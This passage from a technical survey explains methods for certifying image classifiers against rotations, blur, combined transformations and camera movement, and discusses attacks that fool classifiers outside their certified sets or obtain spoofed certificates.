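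The distributional guarantee concerns images like those in the test set. Fischer and colleagues measure the interpolation error on sample images, choose a bound E that covers nearly all of the measured errors, and compute the share of images certified, which should then hold for new images from the same source. The individual guarantee concerns a single image received in use, which may already be rotated. For norm balls this needs no extra work, because if the label is constant within a distance r of the received image and the attacker moved the original by less than r, the original lies inside that ball. But for rotations, turning the received image back does not recover the original, so a proof about further rotations of the received image does not cover the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore use the received image and the permitted angles to compute an interval of possible values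 for each pixel of the unknown original, and bound the interpolation error over all of those possible originals.

An implementation bug affected figures in the conference version of the paper. In the corrected version, the individual method certified 81 per cent of attacked MNIST digits for rotations within 10 degrees, and g was right on 82 per cent of them. It took about 25 seconds per digit. It certified 59 per cent for shifts of up to one pixel in each direction. The main results for this method cover only MNIST, and the intervals for the unknown original can become very loose.

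The corrected distributional results for rotations within 30 degrees are 90 per cent on MNIST and 22 per cent on CIFAR-10, with a separate E for each test image. The best figure on ImageNet is 16 per cent, but Fischer and colleagues point out that this certificate holds only against attackers who choose rotations at random. Finding the largest error over all angles took too long for large images, so they used the largest error over 10 random rotations. The same restriction applies to the 50 per cent they highlight in their introduction, which is for a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

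With a single E for all images, raising E covers more images but lowers the share that can be certified. On ImageNet, E = 0.95 was large enough for at least 75 per cent of images, and 12 per cent of them were certified for rotations within 30 degrees. Raising E to 1.35 covered 99 per cent of images, but the certified share fell to 6 per cent because the inner vote had to withstand a larger error.

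### TSS: covering every angle with balls

For rotation, Li and colleagues use random pixel noise instead of random angles. As the angle goes from −30 to 30 degrees, the rotated versions of x trace a curve through the space of images. TSS rotates x to N evenly spaced angles and uses pixel noise to certify a Euclidean ball around each of the N resulting images. If the classifier gives the correct label throughout every ball and the balls together cover the curve, the certificate holds at every angle in the range. This method never needs to apply one rotation after another.

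The balls cover the curve if M < R, where R is the smallest of the N certified radii and M is the largest distance from any rotated version of x to the nearest sampled one. Li and colleagues use the term "interpolation error" for M too, although M measures the gaps between samples, not the effect of resampling twice. With pixel noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a 90 to 10 vote at every sampled angle, R is 0.64, so every rotated image must be within that distance of a sample.

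Finding M requires care because the worst angle may lie between the ones a program tries. Within each gap, TSS computes the distances at n further angles. It then adds a margin based on the most the squared distance can change per degree, much as DeepG lowers its lines. Using two levels of sampling saves a great deal of computation because computing a distance takes much less work than computing a vote. On CIFAR-10, with N = 556 and n = 200, bounding M took less than 2 seconds per image. The bound does not depend on the network, so it can be computed once and reused for any classifier.

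The votes could take up to 10,000 runs of f at each angle, or 5.6 million per CIFAR-10 image. TSS uses far fewer because it stops voting at an angle as soon as the radius is certain to exceed M, and stops processing an image at the first angle that fails. Certification still took between 200 and 2,000 seconds for an ImageNet image. TSS also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, so that no content enters or leaves at the corners as the angle changes. This removes about a fifth of a square photograph from the classifier's input.

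The table gives the certified accuracies of TSS on 500 test images per dataset, with the range in brackets. Blur ranges are variances in squared pixels.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 98.2% (±50%) | 87.0% (±40%) | 70.0% (±40%) |
| Gaussian blur | 90.6% (up to 36) | 63.6% (up to 16) | 51.6% (up to 36) |
| Movement, mirrored edges | 99.6% (8 pixels) | 80.8% (20 pixels) | 50.0% (100 pixels) |
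| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
| Scaling | 97.2% (±30%) | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) |
| Rotation and brightness | 97.0% (±50°, ±20%) | 61.4% (±30°, ±20%) | 26.8% (±30°, ±20%) |

The 30.4 per cent for ImageNet holds against any choice of angle within 30 degrees, unlike the 16 per cent of Fischer and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 30 degrees, TSS certified 63.6 per cent of images, while DeepG certified 10.6 per cent with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Within 10 degrees, the two approaches give similar results. TSS certified 70.6 per cent, and Super-DeepG has since certified, without sampling error, 65 of 100 images on another network.

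Rotation results on photographs are much lower than brightness results because the noise is again added to the pixels, which damages the picture. The rotation classifier correctly classified only 46.2 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images. Halving the noise raised that figure to 55.6 per cent but made the balls too small to cover most curves, so certified accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent. Doubling the original noise gave 32.2 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 20.0 per cent certified accuracy.

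This drawback removes most of the practical gain. Under the strongest rotation attack that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet, the TSS classifier was right on 37.8 per cent of images and the ordinary network on 37.0 per cent. For scaling, the ordinary network did better, with 49.8 per cent against 36.4 per cent for TSS. A stronger attack might lower the ordinary network's figures, but no attack within the certified range can push TSS below its certified accuracy, apart from a small sampling error. For rotation and scaling of photographs, users of TSS get that guarantee but should not expect fewer errors.

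### A network that imitates the transformation

Many common distortions have no convenient composition rule. Defocus blur spreads each point over an evenly weighted disc, and doing so twice puts extra weight in the middle, which no single disc does. Zoom blur averages copies of the image at several magnifications, and pixelation replaces blocks of pixels with single values. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate, a neural network that imitates such a distortion, and give it a form that almost composes:

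T(x, a) ≈ H(F₁(a) + F₂(x)).

F₂ turns the image into a code, F₁ turns the parameter into a change to that code, and H turns the sum back into an image. F₁ is linear in the practical version, so raising the parameter a by a fixed amount always adds the same vector to the code, just as a brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel.

The trouble is that the attacker hands over a finished image, which has to pass through F₂ again. Composition would be exact if the code of the altered image were the original code plus the step for a. Let D be the largest mismatch between how fast the code of the altered image really changes with a and how fast F₁ moves it. Hao and colleagues cover this mismatch with additional noise on the code. If s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise on the parameter and s₂ that of the noise on the code, the certified radius is

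R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2K), with K = √(1/s₁² + D²/s₂²).

With D = 0 this is the brightness formula. If s₁ = 0.3 and s₂ = 0.1, raising D from 0 to 0.4 shrinks the radius for a 90 to 10 vote from 0.38 to 0.25. More noise on the code would recover part of this loss, but it would also make the images harder to classify.

So far the certificate applies only to the surrogate. To extend it to the real distortion, Hao and colleagues assume that the surrogate's image is always within a distance e of the real one. The radius for the real distortion is then at least R(1 − Ce), where C depends on the surrogate and not on the classifier. Their reported accuracies include this correction. The theorem requires a bound on the worst error over the whole range of the parameter, and a low average error on test images does not establish one. D is also a maximum over a continuous range, so a user has to trust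 how both maxima were bounded, as well as the vote.

On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 25.0 per cent of images for defocus blur, 44.6 per cent for zoom blur and 45.3 per cent for pixelation. Earlier methods had no certificates for these transformations. The MNIST figures were between 87 and 94 per cent, and there are no ImageNet figures. Under an attack using defocus blur, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 25.5 per cent, only half a point above the certified figure, so better proofs could barely raise that figure. An ordinary network's accuracy under the same attack was 16.6 per cent. For rotations within 10 degrees, for which TSS has a specially derived bound, GSmooth certified 65.6 per cent and TSS 70.6 per cent.

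### Several changes at once

A real photograph may be darker, blurrier and off-centre at the same time. For changes that compose, Li and colleagues derive one condition for the combination. Leave contrast fixed, and let d be the square root of (b/s_b)² + (t/s_t)², where b is the brightness change, t the distance moved, and s_b and s_t the standard deviations of the matching noise. With exponential blur noise of rate r, the image passes for blurs up to a if

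pA > 1 − e^(−ra)(1 − Φ(d)).

pA must exceed 0.82 if ra = 1 and nothing else changes, 0.84 if d = 1 without any blur, and 0.94 if both changes are made together. Each added change uses up some of the same margin of votes without increasing the number of votes, whereas each parameter added to a deterministic search multiplies the number of cells.

Contrast complicates this because it rescales any brightness shift. If the transformation is e^k(x + b), a contrast change of k followed by a random shift ε has the effect of a shift of e^(−k)ε on the original scale. Because the noise is rescaled as well as shifted, Li and colleagues first lower pA to allow for the rescaling. TSS certified 32.8 per cent of ImageNet images against a combination of blur with variance up to 10, movement up to 10, and brightness and contrast changes within 20 per cent.

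Rotation can join in through the balls. If s_p is the standard deviation of the pixel noise, then rotation combined with brightness changes up to b requires

R > √(M² + (s_p b/s_b)²).

Adding brightness changes of 20 per cent lowered the certified accuracy on ImageNet only from 30.4 to 26.8 per cent. Covering the brightness change with pixel noise alone would have required a radius of about 78. But a second change that does not compose, such as scaling, would require a grid of samples instead of a row. Li and colleagues note that chains of more than two transformations soon produce images that people struggle to recognize, so a certificate for a long chain may require the original label for images that no longer have a right answer.

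*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces these separate derivations with one numerical procedure for any combination that composes. The procedure draws random parameters and computes how strongly the probability density of each one responds to a small additional change. It then sorts the parameters by this response and assigns the winner's votes to those that respond most, which is the worst case for a given share of votes. This gives a limit on how fast the share can fall. Adding up the limits along the path from the unaltered image to the altered one shows whether the share could drop to a half. In the running example, the result for brightness is again 0.38. The limits have a numerical error because they are computed from samples and a grid, but Korzh and colleagues show that this error shrinks as the number of samples increases.

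The procedure extends certification to combinations of transformations that had no formula. For example, General Lipschitz certified 62 per cent of ImageNet images against contrast changes combined with gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power. Its advantage over TSS in certified accuracy is doubtful. For brightness changes combined with movements of up to 56 pixels in each direction, Korzh and colleagues report 46 per cent for General Lipschitz and 2 per cent for TSS. But for movement alone they obtained 28 per cent with TSS, while Li and colleagues had certified 50.0 per cent over a wider range. For blur, movement, brightness and contrast combined, General Lipschitz certified 20 per cent, while TSS had certified 32.8 per cent over wider ranges. The two groups trained their networks differently, and Korzh and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per image where Li and colleagues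 drew 100,000. These choices apparently matter at least as much as the formula. General Lipschitz still does not cover rotation, because rotations do not compose.

### The figures in 2026

The certified accuracies from 2020 to 2023, including the 30.4 per cent for rotation on ImageNet, still appear to be the best for these transformations. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it works on large networks of any design, and cites geometric transformations as one of the extensions of smoothing. The paper itself is about using smoothing on models that produce text.

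Much of the newer work, such as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), concerns pixel noise. It is still relevant to rotation because both TSS and the method of Fischer and colleagues rely on pixel-noise certificates. Fischer and colleagues name the base network's robustness to such noise as their main limitation and expect any progress there to improve their results directly. One way to improve it is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, before the classifier receives it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the resulting mismatch between the cleaned images and those the classifier was trained on. A rotation certificate built on these stronger classifiers should beat 30.4 per cent, but by how much remains to be measured.

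Other researchers use voting over image changes for which they have no composition rule. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), a classifier of radar images votes over artificially generated views of the same target. With the same number of votes, this method withstood attacks better than voting over copies with pixel noise, and it also raised accuracy on unaltered images. These results, like those for Fischer and colleagues' heuristic version, show accuracy under attack but do not certify it.

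Hu and colleagues, who build deterministic certificates, object to smoothing in general. They consider even a failure rate below 0.1 per cent unacceptable where security is critical, and they think the thousands of runs per image require too much computation. Certifying rotation takes several minutes or more per photograph, which is a serious obstacle. The failure rate seems a smaller worry, because about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs get no correct certificate for rotations within 30 degrees.

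## Certifying against camera movement: road signs, rooms and runways

A program can rotate an image using only its pixels and the angle, but one photograph does not determine the picture the camera would take after moving. In a pinhole camera, the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the right of the line of sight and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves s metres to the right, the point shifts left by fs/Z pixels. With f = 500 and a movement of 10 centimetres, a sign 2 metres away shifts by 25 pixels and a house 20 metres away by 2.5. The photograph does not record Z, and the sign's shift may uncover part of the house for which the original has no pixels.

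A perturbation set for camera movement therefore needs a description of the scene as well as a range of movements. Durand and colleagues use the simplest description, which assumes that everything relevant lies on one plane, such as a traffic sign or a road surface.

### Flat scenes

Write a pixel position as p = (u, v, 1). If the scene is flat, a 3 by 3 matrix called a homography converts positions in the first view into positions in the second:

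p′ = Hp, with H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

Dividing p′ by its third entry gives the new pixel. The matrix K contains the focal length and the image centre. It turns directions into pixel positions, and K⁻¹ does the reverse. The rotation R and the translation t convert a point X in the first camera's coordinates to RX + t in the second's. Points on the plane satisfy nᵀX + d = 0, where n is a unit vector perpendicular to the plane and |d| is the plane's distance from the first camera.

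The formula follows from the equation of the plane. For any point X on the plane, −nᵀX/d equals 1, so RX + t = (R − tnᵀ/d)X. The right-hand side is a matrix times X, and the final division cancels the length of X, so only its direction matters. If the camera rotates without changing position, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so it holds for scenes of any shape.

Besides flatness, Durand and colleagues assume that nothing blocks the camera's view of the plane as the viewpoint changes, and that the lens is known, so software can remove its distortion beforehand. They bound each output pixel's value above and below with piecewise linear functions, which they fit and shift as in the methods for plain rotation.

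Computing the shift requires a limit on how fast the pixel can change, which the division in the homography complicates. For yaw, which turns the camera left or right by an angle ψ, a pixel w columns from the centre takes its value from a point f·tan(ψ + arctan(w/f)) columns from the centre. The tangent grows without limit as its argument approaches 90 degrees, but in the experiments this would take a yaw of at least 72 degrees, far outside the tested ranges. Within those ranges, a formula gives the greatest speed of the source point, which the program combines with the steepest brightness slopes in the image and the slope of the fitted line. The certificate depends on correct code as well as on the theorem. The program at first left out the slope of the line, which can make the shift too small and the bound invalid. Durand and colleagues corrected this in April 2026.

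VENUS, a complete verifier, used the bounds to check robustness on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the share it proved robust.

| Camera movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
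| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The formulas for the last three rows place the picture on the ground, like a road marking. The bottom of the picture shows ground close to the camera, so it shifts most when the camera moves sideways, and the picture shears. A sign on a pole, facing the camera, would slide across the image instead. Roll is an ordinary rotation of the picture. Durand and colleagues suggest that networks cope better with rotation and shear partly because training often includes them. This can't be the whole explanation, because vertical movement also has a simple effect in their formulas, a stretch, and the CIFAR-10 network was robust to it on only 24 per cent of images.

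On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76 per cent for yaws within 1 degree to 57 per cent within 3 degrees, 25 per cent within 5 and zero within 10. If the tangent stays defined for yaws below 72 degrees, the focal length must be at least about 1.5 times the image's width, so a yaw of 10 degrees shifts the digit by about a quarter of the frame and can push part of it out of view. The bounds also become looser as the range grows, although splitting the range may help, as it did with plain rotation.

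### Counterexamples and timeouts

VENUS may prove that the label stays the same, find a misclassified image within the pixel bounds, or run out of time, so the zeros for traffic signs do not mean that every sign has a counterexample. It ran out of time twice on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST, so it nearly always reached a definite answer about the bounds on these two datasets. But the bounds also include images that no camera position produces, and Durand and colleagues do not count how many of the misclassified images match a real view.

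They report 178 timeouts on the traffic signs, which would be 30 per cent of the 600 combinations of image and movement, but their supplementary table shows none. With a wider CIFAR-10 network, there were also timeouts for about half of the images under pitch and yaw.

The traffic-sign network is also unusually weak. Its weights can only be +1 or −1, it takes images of 30 by 30 pixels, and it labels 81.5 per cent of ordinary German test signs correctly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for three networks of this type under small independent changes to each pixel. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and the best tool found counterexamples in 36. The zeros are therefore better evidence about this benchmark network than about sign recognition or camera movement. Replacing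 the black borders of the transformed signs with mirrored image content did not change the zeros.

### Rooms with depth

Tables, cups and walls do not lie on one plane, so *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the scene with a point cloud, a list of points in space with their colours. To draw the view from any camera position, a program projects all the points and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands in it. This accounts for depth and for objects that hide one another.

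This also avoids the interpolation problem of the previous section. The program draws every view afresh from the point cloud, so moving the camera by a and then by ε gives exactly the view for a + ε. The smoothed classifier can therefore vote over random camera positions, and the brightness formula applies to distances moved and to angles turned about a fixed axis. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a 90 to 10 vote, the certified radius is 12.8 centimetres.

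Hu, Liu and colleagues tested this on MetaRoom, a simulated dataset of 20 household objects, each on a table in an empty room 3 metres square. For each of 120 test images, they used 1,000 random camera positions and set the confidence level at 99 per cent. With one network design, they certified 81.7 per cent of images for movements within 10 centimetres along the line of sight, 70.8 per cent for sideways movements within 5 centimetres and 96.7 per cent for yaw rotations within 2.5 degrees.

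Small random camera movements leave the picture sharp, unlike pixel noise, so voting reduced accuracy only slightly. But when the researchers tried 100 sideways camera positions per image and counted an image as correct only if the network got all of them right, voting raised the score from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent. On a real robot arm with a camera in its hand, where they did not compute certificates, the gains were between 0.1 and 3.5 percentage points.

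The program needs a dense point cloud of the whole room to draw the views. Without one, a robot would have to shake its camera and photograph the scene from many positions before each decision. The certificate also depends on the point cloud being accurate, so it does not cover changes made since the scan, such as a moved chair.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, reduce the number of views. As TSS does for rotated images, they use pixel noise to certify balls around the views from evenly spaced camera positions along one axis. The way the program draws the views makes it easy to check that the balls leave no gaps. As the camera moves, each pixel keeps one colour until it shows a different point. If the spacing between camera positions is smaller than the shortest movement over which any pixel keeps its colour,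 every pixel in an intermediate view matches one of the two neighbouring views. If those two views are a distance D apart, the squared distances from the intermediate view to each of them add up to D². The intermediate view therefore lies within D/√2 of the nearer one, so a certified radius above D/√2 around both neighbours covers every view between them.

For movements within 1 centimetre along the line of sight, this used 3,500 views, compared with 10,000 for camera motion smoothing. A program can draw the views once in advance, and the deployed classifier only adds noise to the picture it receives. But certification requires a separate vote on each view, so using fewer views does not necessarily reduce the network's computation.

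Certified accuracy was 39.2 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for camera motion smoothing. Within 2 centimetres, the figures were 30.0 and 47.5 per cent. Hu, Liu and colleagues report about 80 per cent certified accuracy with 30 per cent of the views, but that 80 per cent is their method's accuracy as a share of camera motion smoothing's (39.2 divided by 49.1). The method also relied on a diffusion model to clean the noisy images, and its certified accuracy was 22.3 per cent without it.

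Another version needs only the points visible from the starting position, which a depth camera can supply. It required 5,900 views and certified about the same share of images, but it assumes that no point hidden at the start later appears in front of a visible point at nearly the same place in the image. This assumption is a milder form of the no-obstruction assumption for flat scenes, and a user would have to check it for each scene. None of the pixel-wise experiments used real photographs.

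*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends work on camera movement from the robustness of perception to the set of actions a camera-guided robot might take.

### Ten micrometres in the MetaRoom benchmark

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) proposes a deterministic method, instead of smoothing, for safety-critical robots. The method again starts from a dense point cloud. A simplified version of the task became a benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organizers run verification tools on the same problems.

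For each image, the benchmark gives each pixel's lowest and highest values as the camera moves through a small range. The tools have to prove that one of two small networks, with four or six layers, keeps its label for every combination of pixel values within those limits. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the three best tools each solved 99 of 100 problems, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for 6.

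The ranges, however, are as small as 10 micrometres and 0.00025 degrees. Moving 10 micrometres towards an object 2.8 metres away enlarges its image by about 4 parts in a million, though a few pixels can still change abruptly when a point crosses from one into the next. Camera motion smoothing covered a range 10,000 times as wide on larger networks, but with a small chance of error.

The benchmark lets every pixel vary independently, so some of the six counterexamples may combine pixel values that no single camera position produces. With 99 per cent of the benchmark solved, it can measure little further progress. A version with wider ranges and pixels that vary together would be more informative.

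### Runways and approval for aircraft

Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, which a pilot could use when deciding whether to continue a landing. They trained it on pictures of landing approaches, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels to make them small enough for the verifier to process. Training included random rotations and changes of perspective, but no method designed to make the network robust. On ordinary test images, the classifier missed 26 of 187 visible runways and wrongly detected a runway in 36 of 469 images without one.

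VENUS was run only on images that the classifier labelled correctly. It certified 16 per cent of them for camera translations of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. The translation result is hard to interpret without the camera's height. A sideways step of 10 centimetres shifts the bottom row of these images by about 0.016 pixels from 100 metres above flat ground, but by about 1.6 pixels from 1 metre. The rotation result is more clearly discouraging, because rotation has the same effect at any height and an aircraft's attitude varies by more than a degree during an approach.

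Even a perfect score on these ranges would cover very little of a landing. A straight 3-kilometre approach contains 30,000 segments of 10 centimetres, even at a single height, sideways position and attitude.

The aviation industry wants evidence of this kind. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the manufacturer Collins Aerospace calls checks of correctness and robustness crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions, which is part of getting approval from the authorities. Durand and colleagues argue that the guarantees must hold under foreseeable operating conditions. They chose an advisory task because a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), both from 2024, recommend starting with uses of low criticality.

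Using the classifier to advise a pilot fits that recommendation, but the certificates cover only small camera movements around individual test images. They leave out foreseeable conditions such as fog, glare and vehicles on the runway. At present, certification is more useful to engineers for finding weaknesses before deployment than as evidence that the classifier is safe to use in flight.

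## Misclassified images outside the certified set

Fog, glare and vehicles lie outside the runway classifier's certified sets because nobody included them when defining the sets. An attacker can search for errors outside these sets. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups searched for such errors in classifiers with valid certificates, and each found images that people recognize but the classifier gets wrong.

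### Digits and photographs from image generators

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) generated images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. They trained a network that turns a random code and a requested label into a picture, then searched for codes that produced handwritten digits an MNIST classifier would get wrong. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 94.2 per cent at a maximum distance of 0.1. The researchers collected 1,000 misclassified digits for each of the ten labels and asked five people to label each digit, with the option of saying it was not a legitimate digit. For 88.8 per cent of the digits, the majority chose the label requested from the generator.

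The collection includes only images that the classifier got wrong, so the 88.8 per cent is the share of these errors that people could read as the intended digit, not the classifier's error rate on generated digits. The share ranged from 57.3 per cent for 1s to 96.3 per cent for 8s. Song and colleagues do not call the defence broken, because its proof does not cover such images.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, did something similar with photographs. Their generator has separate controls for style, such as viewpoint, colours and materials, and for fine detail. They adjusted one or the other until a classifier mislabelled the image. They tested a smoothed ImageNet classifier, built with the method of Cohen and colleagues, on 400 images of each kind. Its accuracy was 63.1 per cent on unaltered images, 37.8 per cent after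 changes in detail and 21.7 per cent after changes in style. In a sample of 2,400 images with altered style, the majority of three people chose the right label for 98.7 per cent.

The search stopped as soon as the targeted network misclassified the image. The smoothed classifier still classified some of the images correctly, so the target was presumably an ordinary network. A search aimed at the smoothed classifier itself would probably have caused more misclassifications.

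*SPOOF* (2025) reports that uncertified classifiers with newer network designs still give near-certain labels to images that resemble nothing.

### A constant answer and a correct one

The altered images in these experiments lay outside the certified sets. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that a misclassified image can itself have a large certified radius. They added smooth changes in light and shade, which look natural but move an image a long way in Euclidean distance, and searched for changes that gave most noisy copies of the image the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for the altered images and 0.47 for unaltered ones. If all the remaining noisy copies get a single other label, these radii correspond to about 90 and 83 per cent of copies getting the most common label.

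The space of images can be drawn as a sheet of paper. A solid vertical line separates the images that the classifier labels "bird", on the left, from those it labels "car", on the right. Further right, a dashed line separates the images that people call birds from those they call cars. The strip between the lines contains birds that the classifier labels "car".

An ordinary bird photograph is a dot to the left of the solid line, and its certificate is a circle of radius 0.47 that does not cross the line. The altered photograph is a dot inside the strip. If the strip is wide enough, a circle of radius 0.65 fits around that dot too. Both certificates are valid because the classifier's label is constant inside each circle, but the label is wrong everywhere in the second circle. The circles cannot overlap, because the classifier gives each image only one label, so the two photographs must be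 at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12 apart. The attacker therefore has to leave the first circle, which the first certificate does not prevent.

A verifier works only with the solid line. Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificates "spoofed" but note that they are technically correct.

The altered images had larger average radii than the unaltered ones in all four CIFAR-10 settings. On ImageNet, their average was larger in only one of three settings, and only slightly (0.31 against 0.30). In the other two, which used more noise, the altered images had smaller averages (0.38 against 0.61 and 0.64 against 1.04). The ImageNet search covered only ten target labels to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

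Deterministic certificates have the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds, using a maximum distance of 8/255. On average, about 33 per cent of the altered images received a certificate for a wrong label, while 28 to 29 per cent of unaltered images received one for the right label.

For ordinary mistakes, a large certified radius is some evidence that the label is correct. *RAT* (2025) found that misclassified images tend to lie closer to a change of label than correctly classified ones, and that an estimate of this distance detects errors better than other common confidence measures. Ghiasi and colleagues also got far fewer certificates when they attacked the label alone. But an attacker who knows that the user looks at the radius can search for a large one. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* uses random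 sampling to help the attacker, guaranteeing with a stated probability that random variants of an altered image are misclassified.

*Position* concludes that users cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the image, since the smallest change that alters the label may restore the correct one. It also warns that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommends showing them only to trusted people.

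### The case for certifying small sets

Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend certification on ℓp norm balls in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), while accepting that real attackers need not stay inside them. They call robustness to small pixel changes a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, because a change that people cannot see should not change the label. They also argue that a norm ball can be defined mathematically, unlike human judgements of similarity, and that a proof ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks.

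Two theorems make the last claim precise. First, if an attacker can move each image by at most r, and no such move changes the label people would give, then the classifier's accuracy under any such attack is at least its certified accuracy at radius r, up to the error from measuring on a finite test set. Second, if a received image has a certificate of radius r, the classifier gives the original image the same label, so the attack did not change the classifier's output. Norm balls give this second guarantee without extra work.

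Both proofs assume that the attacker changes the image by at most r. Ghiasi and colleagues changed their images by more than that, so the original lay outside the certified ball and neither proof applied. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the classifier gives the altered image the same label as the original, and that label may be wrong.

The minimal-requirement argument is hard to dispute. An adversarial example inside the ball is also an unrestricted one, so a classifier that fails there cannot be safe against freer attackers. But the requirement is robustness, and a network can be robust without a proof. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10 at a maximum distance of 2/255:

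| Training | Correct, unaltered images | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | – | – |
| Adversarial (on attacked images) | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Best certified training | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |

The zero means the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Requiring a certificate would rule out the adversarially trained network, even though it was more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images. A stronger attack might lower its accuracy on attacked images below 72.4 per cent. Mangal and colleagues argue that a trade-off is not inevitable, because a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify exists if images with different labels are far enough apart. The theorem does not provide a way to train such a function, and in these experiments the certified network was about 12 points less accurate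 on unaltered images.

The guarantee does not limit the worst case against an attacker who can use any image, because the attacker can choose one outside the ball. It may force the attacker to be more conspicuous. Song and colleagues enlarged the permitted pixel changes to a maximum distance of 0.2, at which point an ordinary attack fooled the certified classifier on 83.5 per cent of digits. People shown an altered digit next to a real one picked out the altered one 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.2 per cent for generated digits and 50 per cent for guessing. But being conspicuous matters only if someone is checking. In Song and colleagues' example, an attacker manufactures a new stop sign with a different font or size, and people only have to recognize it as a stop sign.

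Mangal and colleagues also call norm-ball robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds, and cite work in which training for one improved the other. The evidence is mixed. Song and colleagues generated digits to fool one network, then tested several other classifiers on them. The certified classifier was right on 84.3 per cent, while two networks with ordinary training were right on 92.7 and 95.1 per cent. The networks differed in design as well as training, so the guarantee may not have caused the lower accuracy, but it clearly didn't help enough to offset those differences.

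Mao and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using one network design and 15 kinds of corruption absent from the training data. Training for certificates on MNIST greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and reduced it considerably on others. This training failed on brightness, one of the simplest semantic transformations. Networks with higher certified accuracy were not consistently more accurate on the corrupted digits. A developer who cares about a particular corruption therefore has to test for it, whatever the certified accuracy.

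Training on images like the attacker's helps more directly. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a scene classifier on their generated images, and its accuracy under the same kind of attack rose from zero to 78.4 per cent, with no loss on ordinary photographs. This defence is experimental, however, and a different generator might still produce images that the classifier mislabels.

Even inside the ball, attackers may be able to exploit errors in the certifier's software. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler et al. (2025) found such an error in a certifier by Leino et al. If the network gave every label the same score for an image, the certifier would certify that image at any radius. An attacker who knows the network can search for such images, and Tobler et al. found them for three datasets. Programmers can fix this bug, unlike errors outside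 the ball, and Tobler et al. wrote a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof.

### Rotation and blur

Mangal and colleagues cite rotation as an example of how norm-ball methods extend to other changes, because researchers certify it by bounding the angle much as they would bound the change to a pixel's value. The resulting certificates cover images that a small pixel ball leaves out, so an attacker who can only rotate an image can't change the classifier's prediction within the certified range of angles.

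Song and colleagues' digits are not rotated or blurred copies of test digits. Poursaeed and colleagues' style changes can alter the colours, pose and even the objects in a scene at the same time, which no rotation angle or blur strength can do.

A rotation certificate can also hold for a wrong label. A classifier that calls a bird a car at every angle within 30 degrees meets the definition. Ghiasi and colleagues tested only norm balls, but a smoothing certificate for brightness also depends on a vote. If nearly all the brightened and darkened copies of a bird get the label "car", that wrong label is certified over a wide brightness range.

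If the range of angles is too wide, the set includes images that should get a different label, the same problem that Tramèr and colleagues found with large norm balls. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so the range has to stop well before that. Yet no range of angles will include a 6 in unfamiliar handwriting. Adding more transformations enlarges the set, but some recognizable images will still fall outside it.

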